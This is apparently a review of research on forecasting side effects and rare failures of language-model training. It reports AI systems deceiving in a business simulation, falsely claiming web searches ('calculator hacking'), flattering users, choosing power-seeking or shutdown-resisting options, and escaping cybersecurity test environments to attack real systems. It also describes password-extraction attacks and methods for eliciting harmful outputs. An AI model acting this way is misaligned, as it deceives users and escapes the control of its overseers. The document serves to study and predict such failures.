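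How much freedom a question gives the model may confound the correlation. A request for advice leaves much more room for an evil answer than a request to translate a sentence. In the three advice datasets, the open-ended questions also lay closer to the training data, so distance may partly measure this freedom. But the correlation also appeared in the insecure-code data, where open-endedness and distance were not linked.

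The measure doesn't depend on the answers in the training data, because it is computed from the model's internal activations at the end of each question, before any answer begins. A dataset with the same medical questions and good answers would give the same distances, although good advice doesn't make models misaligned. Forecasters can therefore use distance to predict where misalignment will spread once they know that a dataset causes it, but not whether a dataset will cause it.

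Distance also fails to predict harmfulness when a question's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. The researchers made several versions of eight standard test questions by adding a few random tokens to the end of each. The harmfulness scores for versions of the same question had an average spread of 51 to 74 points, depending on the model. Distance had almost no correlation with these changes (−0.06 to −0.12 in three models). A formula fitted to the harmfulness scores of the 822 earlier answers did much better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But those scores come from the fine-tuned model, so the formula can forecast the effect of new wordings only after training.

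### A shared direction or an evil persona

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* disputes two accounts of emergent misalignment that are more popular than its own. Each would give forecasters something different to look for.

In one account, misalignment corresponds to a single direction in a model's activations. Anna Soligo and colleagues found such a direction by comparing averages of a misaligned model's activations. Pushing a model's activations along this direction makes the model more misaligned, and removing the direction makes it less so. Models trained on different harmful datasets had very similar directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. If this held for all harmful data, a forecaster would only need to test whether a dataset pushes the model in that direction.

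*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found the same similarity among advice datasets, but not between advice and code. In one Olmo model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04, so they were unrelated. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised that rate to 15.3 per cent. The last result comes from one model, but it shows that a test built on one kind of data can give misleading results on another.

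The format of the data had a large effect on how much misalignment it caused. In one dataset of odd tastes, a user asks what kind of music the model likes, and it says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. The researchers rewrote this as a request for a function that returns the model's favourite music, with the same answer inside the code. They also rewrote bad medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice. On average, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. This makes sense if misalignment spreads to questions similar to those in the training data, since the test questions look much more like requests for advice than like programming tasks.

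The other account is that fine-tuning brings out a character the model learned in pretraining. Pretraining data contains a lot of dialogue by villains, cynics and satirists, and the model learns to continue it. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens whichever character makes that advice more likely, along with that character's other habits. This would explain why a model fine-tuned on bad advice about car maintenance can suggest robbing a bank.

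Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a second network to separate GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, then looked for those whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad data. The feature with the strongest influence on misalignment responds, in ordinary text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the normal GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. The rise in this feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. Some of the reasoning models they trained to give bad answers also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

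To test the persona account, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models instructed to be evil. The instructed models gave more harmful answers on average, but distance from the training data didn't consistently predict which answers were harmful. The correlation ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models and averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 for the fine-tuned models. The paper concludes that emergent misalignment is "fundamentally different from persona changes".

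That conclusion goes too far. The comparison is evidence against the model becoming equally evil whatever the question. But Wang and colleagues' account doesn't require that, because a character could appear more strongly on questions that resemble the training data. Their evidence also includes interventions, whereas the distance result is a correlation. And they found that different datasets strengthen different mixtures of features and lead to different misbehaviour, with insecure code unlike the rest. This fits the other paper's emphasis on dependence on data.

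A forecaster can use the two accounts together. Distance helps predict where the bad answers will appear, and the mixture of characters gives some indication of what they will be like. For example, models trained on obviously wrong advice had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction, and gave more absurd or satirical answers, than models trained on subtly wrong advice.

The persona features can also reveal misalignment before ordinary tests do. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of good and bad examples. Their tests first detected misalignment when 25 per cent of the health data or 75 per cent of the code was bad, but the main persona feature had already risen clearly at 5 per cent. This warning still comes after fine-tuning, and the researchers had picked out the feature by studying a misbehaviour they already knew about. When they ranked features without using the misalignment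 questions, four of the persona features were still among the top 100. However, confirming that such a feature causes harm requires some idea of which harm to test for.

### Simulating the training

A more direct way to forecast is to imitate the effect of the data without training on it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, do this by running the untrained model on the dataset and averaging its internal numbers at the end of each example, separately for each layer. They then ask the model a test question and add a multiple of this average to its internal numbers while it answers:

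new activity = old activity + s × dataset average,

where s sets the strength of the push. If the altered model names pandas as its favourite animal more often than before, they forecast that training on the data would have the same effect.

They tried this on four datasets, each with a hidden preference that is never stated in the examples. Keyword searches found no sign of the preference, and neither did GPT-4o when it read the examples. The table shows how often the model Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

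| Hidden preference | Before training (%) | Forecast (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom are close. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but is off by 76 points, and someone who saw only a predicted rise to 22 per cent might well have gone ahead with the training. The New York forecast has the wrong direction. Training on ordinary data also made the model nearly stop naming the city, so something other than the hidden preference affected the result, and the method didn't detect it.

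The good forecasts also depend partly on hindsight. Wang, Xu and colleagues tried strengths from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which seems to require knowing the answer. The choice of strength matters a lot, because at a strength of 3 the model often produced repetitive nonsense. The direction of the Reagan effect does look robust. At a strength of 1, using four examples from the dataset raised the forecast from 9.4 to 15.6 per cent, and using 256 examples gave nearly the same figure.

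Forecasting is also faster than training. A forecast for Qwen3-14B took about 450 seconds of computing, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for the training itself. When training is this short, though, a cautious developer could train a trial copy and test it, which measures the side effects instead of estimating them. A forecast is more useful when training takes more computing, or when there are many candidate datasets to compare.

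### Forecasts of named failures

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built the largest set of forecasting questions so far. Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a kind of failure, such as flattering the user, and asks for the probability that training will make the failure clearly more common. The more than 5,000 questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. To find the answers, the researchers trained the models and tested them on multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each. They counted a failure as clearly more common only if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

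The test used the five most capable models and datasets that the forecasting methods hadn't been fitted to. The table shows how well each method ranked the cases. The score is the probability that a method gives a higher forecast to a random case where the failure appeared than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Forecaster | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| The model that is about to be trained | 0.45 |
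| 17 leading language models, asked directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four summary numbers | 0.79 |
| A simple formula using the same four numbers | 0.80 |

Two of the four numbers come from a language model that inspects the dataset. One rates how consistently the data pushes towards the failure in question. The other is the highest such rating across all 16 failures, used to measure how strongly the data pushes towards misbehaviour in general. The other two numbers are how often that kind of failure appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already shows it. The formula is a logistic regression, which adds up the four numbers with fitted weights and converts the total into a probability.

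Nearly all the formula's information about the dataset comes from the measure of general misbehaviour. The formula mostly predicts that a dataset will cause trouble, and it predicts specific failures from how common they usually are. Chen and colleagues connect this with the persona account, since a bad character would produce many failures at once. The result fits that account, but the formula would work just as well if another mechanism made failures occur together.

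The forecasts are useful but far from decisive. The failure appeared in about 22 per cent of the test cases. On a set rebalanced so that half the cases were failures, the formula was right 69.7 per cent of the time. If it is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, then in 100 cases with the original failure rate it would correctly predict about 15 of the 22 failures and wrongly predict failure in about 24 of the other 78 cases.

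The formula's probabilities can also be checked with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a failure as 1 and no failure as 0. Lower scores are better. The formula scored 0.134, while always forecasting 22 per cent would score 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well using the same four numbers, but its probabilities were so far off that it scored 0.206, worse than the constant forecast.

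Language models did poorly here, but GPT-5.6 Sol easily beat the researchers in Ye and colleagues' study, which set a different task. Ye and colleagues told their forecasters that every dataset had an effect and asked them to pick the likeliest of eight. Chen and colleagues asked whether one particular effect would appear in a particular model by more than a set margin. A language model may recognise that a dataset leans towards distress more than towards old-fashioned language without knowing whether the lean is strong enough to matter. Developers usually need to know whether it is strong enough, because most of their datasets have no serious side effect and they can't throw them all away.

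Chen and colleagues also used their forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The filtered data generally led to less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions, but in open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1 the improvement was too small to confirm. The forecasts may therefore reflect something specific to multiple-choice tests.

### Effects that nobody has listed

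All these forecasts require someone to name the side effect first, by deciding to score answers for evil, ask about pandas, or put flattery on a list of 16 failures. This is reasonable for known dangers, but it would not have helped predict emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues found by accident.

Ye and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a test without a list of options. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 each complete dataset and asked it to name up to four side effects. A separate run of Opus judged how well these guesses matched the target behaviour. The best of the guesses matched fully for 19 per cent of the datasets, partly for 37 per cent, and weakly or ambiguously for 25 per cent. For the remaining 19 per cent, none matched.

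Some guesses counted as misses had named a different effect that the dataset also had. When Ye and colleagues allowed for this in a sample of 540 datasets, the share with no match at all fell from 9 to 2 per cent. But the scoring was lenient in other ways. Opus had four tries, and the judge could read the fine-tuned model's answers and credit a guess that described them in different words. Before training, a developer would have only the four guesses, with nothing to show which to take seriously. Ye and colleagues didn't ask people the open-ended question.

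Even here, the researchers knew the answers because they had chosen the behaviours themselves, and they would have missed any effect outside their list. Such effects may be common. In the sample of 540, they tested for 18 behaviours instead of eight. Among the datasets that again produced their target behaviour, 96 per cent produced at least one other behaviour, and the average was four. Without the three most common behaviours, which more than half of the datasets produced, the average was still 2.2. Testing for more behaviours might well reveal more side effects.

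Chen and colleagues suggest fitting the forecasting formula with some kinds of failure held out, then testing whether it still flags datasets that cause them. It has a fair chance of doing so because it relies on general misbehaviour, but nobody has yet reported the experiment. If the formula does flag them, a developer could learn that something is likely to go wrong, but not what. The formula would probably not flag the old bird names, since nothing in a list of birds pushes a model towards misbehaviour.

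## Forecasting how often a known failure will occur

Once developers know about a failure, they can test for it and try to forecast how often it will happen after release. A failure that never appears in testing may still occur after release, because people send a popular model far more queries than anyone can test. Researchers have had some success in forecasting failures too rare to show up in a test, but their forecasts can be much too low when the test leaves out a risky kind of query.

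### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a developer tries 3,000 random queries and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3000. This is 5 per cent when p is about 1 in 1,000, so the developer can rule out higher rates with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a billion uses would produce about a million failures.

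In general, the upper bound after n clean tests is about 3/n, so bringing it down to one in a billion would take about three billion clean tests. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, describes the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and warns that it can make them look more common than they are. The bound is the highest rate that is plausible given the data, not an estimate of the true rate, and the failure may never happen.

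Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean test, one that finds no harmful answers, should change an estimate of a model's failure rate. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at a rate of either 1 in 100 or 1 in 200, and both seem equally likely. A clean result on 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50 to about 7 per cent. If the two rates are instead 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same result lowers it only to 44 per cent. A clean test of this size is therefore good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones.

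If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one failure in n uses) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

A failure that occurs once in a million uses on average has a 0.3 per cent chance of appearing in 3,000 tests and a 63 per cent chance of appearing in a million uses, and it is almost certain to appear in ten million.

Using a measured failure rate in this formula assumes that the inputs in testing and in use come from the same distribution. The averager's failure rate, for example, rose from 20 to 80 per cent when its inputs came from a wider range. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) therefore weights a model's test results by the mix of tasks its users give it.

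### Near misses

A test that samples one answer per query usually can't distinguish a query that produces the failure once in 100 tries from one that does so once in 100 million tries, because both will usually pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the failure.

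When queries have different elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing the failure, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one will. Often, though, most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so Jones and colleagues concentrate on forecasting those probabilities.

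### Extending a line beyond the test

The highest elicitation probability tends to rise with the number of queries, because a larger sample is more likely to include rare, dangerous ones. The highest probability in a sample of n queries is usually near the level that one query in n reaches. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, gives a reason to expect this rise to be regular. As samples grow, the maxima of many different distributions approach one of only three forms.

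Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel form. They apply it to a transformed version of the elicitation probability p, which they call the elicitation score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

If the assumption holds, the share S of queries that score above ψ follows a straight line among the highest scores:

log S = aψ + b.

Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one query in n reaches:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

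Every tenfold increase in n therefore adds the same amount to the score. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

The table shows an example with invented numbers. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest score is an estimate of the score that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth-highest is an estimate of the score that one in 100 reaches.

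| One query in | Elicitation probability it reaches | Score ψ | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | Tenth-highest score in the test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | Highest score in the test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 | Forecast |

Here a is about −3.32 and b is about −14.3, using natural logarithms. A developer who sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures, yet the worst of 100,000 queries is forecast to produce the failure one time in ten.

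No theorem guarantees that a language model's elicitation scores have a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues motivate the assumption by analogy with the regular way that models improve with more training, but the main argument for it is how accurate the forecasts are.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested misuse and misaligned actions. For misuse, they had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They calculated the probability that a Claude model would respond with a particular sentence containing harmful information. For misaligned actions, they generated about 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as instructions to act as a medical or sales assistant. They measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to pick the misaligned option in multiple-choice questions about seeking power, resisting shutdown or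 copying itself elsewhere.

They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 or more, up to about three orders of magnitude more queries than they tested. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

| Forecast | Line through the highest scores | Bell curve |
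|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability, misuse | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, misuse | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, misuse | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest elicitation probability, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of queries above a threshold, misaligned actions | 1.0 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72 per cent of the forecasts of the highest misuse probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These misses were on very small probabilities, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The errors for misaligned actions look tiny partly because the probabilities were much larger, which limits how large an error in orders of magnitude can be.

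Counting only one exact sentence misses answers that give the same information in other words. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller, more realistic test, in which they sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, but extended to at most 10,000 queries.

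These results are good enough for a developer to use as a warning that a failure is likely to appear at a larger scale, but they don't yet show that the method works at the scale of a popular chatbot. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extrapolate across six orders of magnitude, twice as far as Jones and colleagues tested.

### Measuring very small probabilities

The method also needs elicitation probabilities, and measuring them by sampling takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6 per cent of them when it gave only its single most likely answer, but when it answered each request 10,000 times, 74 per cent got at least one harmful response.

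To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They shift the model's internal activity in a direction that makes harmful answers more common, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 0.0001 in the original model and 0.2 in the altered one. Each time it appears, they count it as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, of a failure. In 1,000 samples it should appear about 200 times, which adds up to 0.1 of a failure and gives the correct rate of 0.0001. Sampling the original model 1,000 times would probably have produced no harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

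They also found that rewording a request can greatly change its elicitation probability. For one request to the model Phi-4, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated probability from about 1 in a million to 19 per cent. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting the probability for another.

Their forecasts for unseen requests were nevertheless reliable. They estimated the probabilities for 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests and used these estimates to forecast the worst cases among the rest. But they split the requests at random, so nearly every request in the second group also appeared in the first in different words. This tests whether a forecast extends to new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting for new kinds of request.

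Importance sampling can target rare inputs as well as rare answers. Wu and Hilton found in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that searching for inputs that cause a rare output, then correcting for the bias the search introduces, worked better than extrapolating from a small model's internal values. Both methods beat ordinary sampling. However, deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, which is one reason to keep working on extrapolation.

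### Kinds of query missing from the test

Like the parabola, the fitted line is a rule that holds beyond the samples only if the same pattern continues there. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses what happens when the pattern does not continue.

Suppose that, in the invented example, one query in 20,000 is an unusual trick that works nine times in ten. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95 per cent chance of containing no such trick. If it contains none, the line would still forecast a highest elicitation probability of 1 in 10 for 100,000 queries. But those queries would include about five of the tricks, so the true figure would be 9 in 10. The forecast is too low even though both sets of queries come from the same distribution, because the test is too small to include every kind of query.

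Schwarzer and Niekum divide the forecast's error into three main parts. The first is chance variation in the test's highest scores, which makes forecasts based on the top ten scores slightly too high on average. The second is curvature in the true tail, which can push the forecast either way. The third comes from leaving a risky kind of query out of the test, which makes the forecast too low.

Some evidence suggests that real failures cluster in this way. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that when researchers varied the details of school mathematics problems, a small set of inputs caused failures at disproportionately high rates. Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. Jones and colleagues' misuse forecasts were more often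 too high, so whether a forecast is too high or too low depends on the queries and the failure.

A better formula cannot fix a forecast based only on common queries if the model's scores on those queries carry little information about its scores on rare ones, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Their training starts with a large set of queries, which they split at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for real use. They fit the usual line to the highest scores in the test set and extend it. They then adjust the model's weights to reduce

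Σⱼ wⱼ (forecast scoreⱼ − actual scoreⱼ)²,

where j runs over the highest scores in the large set, those too rare for the test set to represent. The weights wⱼ make each order of magnitude beyond the test count equally. They repeat this with new random splits, so the model can't simply learn to fit one particular test set.

Training can also make a model's failures more predictable by making the model fail more often. In a run with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest failure probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum's main method therefore lets a score influence training only when doing so would lower that score.

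They tested the method on a game in which a small language model has to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately hard attempts to extract the password, and 0.32 per cent were much stronger attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts had roughly an 87 per cent chance of containing none of the stronger ones. For passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank by a factor of nearly eight. Simply training the model to leak less often cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

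Both kinds of training also reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so the accuracy of the forecast hardly matters there. A more informative experiment tested a version of the method that changes the model as little as possible. This version cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, which roughly halves the typical error.

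In another test, an agent had to cross a grid, and a few rare layouts were full of traps. Forecastability training cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training for higher reward cut it by a factor of 15. After a simple statistical correction to both forecasts, the factors were 52 for forecastability training and 26 for ordinary training. The agent also earned 27 per cent more reward on familiar layouts after forecastability training.

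The method needs a large training set that includes the rare kinds of query. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the password test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks, training still cut the squared error by a factor of about 59, but the training data included samples of the other families. They tested new passwords and layouts but no new kinds of attack. If a kind of attack were missing from both the training data and the test prompts, the forecast could again be much too low.

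### Forecasts checked after release

In an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, and had a new model write a replacement. They measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the new replies and used those rates as forecasts. After the new model's release, they compared the forecasts with the rates in real conversations.

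According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least that much between models, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84 per cent of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though its error was smaller for eight of the 11 rates that changed substantially.

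The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. The error came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real system rather than from a change in what users asked, so a test can use realistic queries and still fail to resemble real use.

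Forecasts also depend on the choice of queries. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used prompts even further from real use, generated from random numbers. Their estimates of how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers varied substantially with the method of generating prompts. They recommend using such estimates to compare models, not to predict rates in use.

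Even with real conversations, the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Forecasting those still requires extrapolation or importance sampling, and both methods have been checked much less against real use.

### Choosing what to count

Every such forecast depends on a rule for what counts as a failure, so it can't cover side effects that nobody has named. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful answers, the next adds other answers in which the model fails to refuse, and the broadest adds gibberish. The same answers can produce a different forecast under each definition.

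A convenient score can also miss part of the failure. In the password game, the score was based only on the first token of the reply. When Schwarzer and Niekum sampled longer replies from a larger model before they trained it, it leaked the password 388 times, and 170 of those leaks came only after the first token. The trained model didn't leak in any of its sampled replies, so training hadn't just moved the leaks later in the reply, but the score alone could not have shown this.

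## The record of unexpected failures

Researchers can forecast how often a failure will happen only after someone has identified it, and people identified many failures by noticing a model do something odd. Investigators traced the first five cases below at least partly to training, which includes the rewards a model learns from as well as its examples. In the other three, the cause lay partly outside training or is unknown. Several groups have also begun to collect such cases systematically.

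### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

Developers of medical-image networks used to test them mostly on new scans from the hospitals that had supplied the training scans, and hoped the networks would be similarly accurate elsewhere. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues checked this by training a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. They scored how well it ranked patients with pneumonia above patients without it, where guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two institutions but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

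About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays in the training data showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of the NIH ones. Someone who ignored the pictures and ranked every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient would have scored 0.861. A network could also correctly identify an X-ray's institution more than 99.9 per cent of the time, apparently with the help of metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the picture.

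Zech and colleagues then built training sets in which pneumonia was ten times as common at one institution as at the other. Networks trained on these sets did better on new X-rays from the same institutions than networks trained on balanced sets, but showed no clear improvement on the Indiana X-rays. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital as a shortcut. The evidence about the metal markers is weaker because it comes from maps of important image regions, which can mislead.

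### Words that GPT-3 could not repeat

In early 2023 Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found strings that some GPT-3 models could not repeat, although repeating a word should be one of the easiest tasks for a language model. When they asked one model to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". Other strings produced evasions or insults. They discovered the failure by accident, after noticing a cluster of very strange tokens while grouping tokens by the numbers that represent them inside open models that share GPT-3's vocabulary.

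The likely cause is a mismatch between the text used to choose the tokens and the text used to train the model. Before training a language model, developers run a program over some text to find strings that occur often and give each its own token. Several of the strange tokens were the usernames of people who posted constantly on a Reddit forum devoted to counting upwards. If the developers then left most of that forum out of the training text, the model would have a token for each name but almost no examples of its use. Its internal numbers for the token would stay close to their random starting values.

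OpenAI didn't publish the data, so for GPT-3 this remains an inference. But in 2024 Sander Land and Max Bartolo tested the idea on many open models by looking for tokens whose weights seemed barely trained, then prompting the models with them. They found such tokens in many of the models. Developers can now use a model's weights to list most of the likely triggers for this failure before anyone types one.

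### An update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had completed the release by Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

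The tests before release had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company released the update because it gave more weight to the test results and user feedback than to the expert testers' impressions.

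OpenAI has only partly traced the cause of the flattery. It initially judged that several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone may have combined to produce it. One was an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. This is plausible, but the company's account doesn't include an experiment in which it retrained the model without one of the changes.

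The account may also explain why the user trial missed the problem. If people tend to approve of answers that flatter them, they will give those answers a thumbs-up, which pushes training towards flattery. They will also prefer the flattering model in a trial, so the trial has the same bias as the reward and can't reveal it.

### Goblins

One of the failures with the most detailed public accounts is a harmless one in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that no test score or training measurement pointed to the problem. In November 2025 users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked the company to include them in the check.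 Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

This did not especially alarm the company. With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became much more common, and a second investigation found most of them in responses from Nerdy, a personality that ChatGPT users could choose and whose instructions called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did.

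The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared the training scores of answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. The company attributes this to a feedback loop. Training rewarded playful answers, some of which contained goblins, so the model mentioned goblins more often. Developers then reused some of the model's answers as examples for further training, which strengthened the habit. They found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, although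 most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

The accidental habits that Murray and colleagues traced to single batches of data were mostly tied to features of the prompt. Mentions of goblins, by contrast, spread well beyond the setting in which training had rewarded them, so someone who checked only Nerdy answers would have underestimated the problem.

The evidence for this account is good but incomplete. OpenAI doesn't explain why goblins appeared before the reward began to favour them. It also doesn't report training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without. Mentions fell when the company retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, but this shows only that fewer people were using the instructions that brought out the most goblins. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had begun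 before anyone found the cause, and OpenAI dealt with the mentions in its coding tool, Codex, by adding an instruction against them.

### Business training and dishonesty

Vending-Bench 2, a simulation built by Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a vending-machine business for a year with $500 to start. The model has to find suppliers, negotiate with them by email, manage stock and set prices. Claude Opus 4.7 did well but behaved dishonestly.

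Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting agents that try to exploit it had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training. Andon Labs then found no clear instances of such behaviour in Opus 4.8, but the new model fell for scams more often and negotiated worse deals. The table shows how much money each model had at the end of the simulated year, at two levels of reasoning effort.

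| Model | Highest reasoning setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post on the same results, suggests that memory problems contributed to the difference, along with honesty. At the highest setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at the second setting. It therefore ran out of room more often and compressed its record of earlier events more than twice as often, which may have lost some of that information. This would explain why it earned less when it reasoned more.

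The claim about dishonesty is harder for outsiders to judge. Anthropic doesn't describe in the system card how it discovered the link, and Opus 4.8 also differs from Opus 4.7 in other ways. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that two other Claude models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, had also used deceptive business practices in the simulation. Either those models had similar training or the training was not the only cause. Anthropic's claim that the training "contributed" is consistent with both explanations.

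### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several developers learned that models had acted on real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests involve breaking into practice networks, and the developers expected the models to attack only those. Forlini (2026) reported that in July several OpenAI models hacked their way out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly* describes a model that created fake identities that summer and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code.

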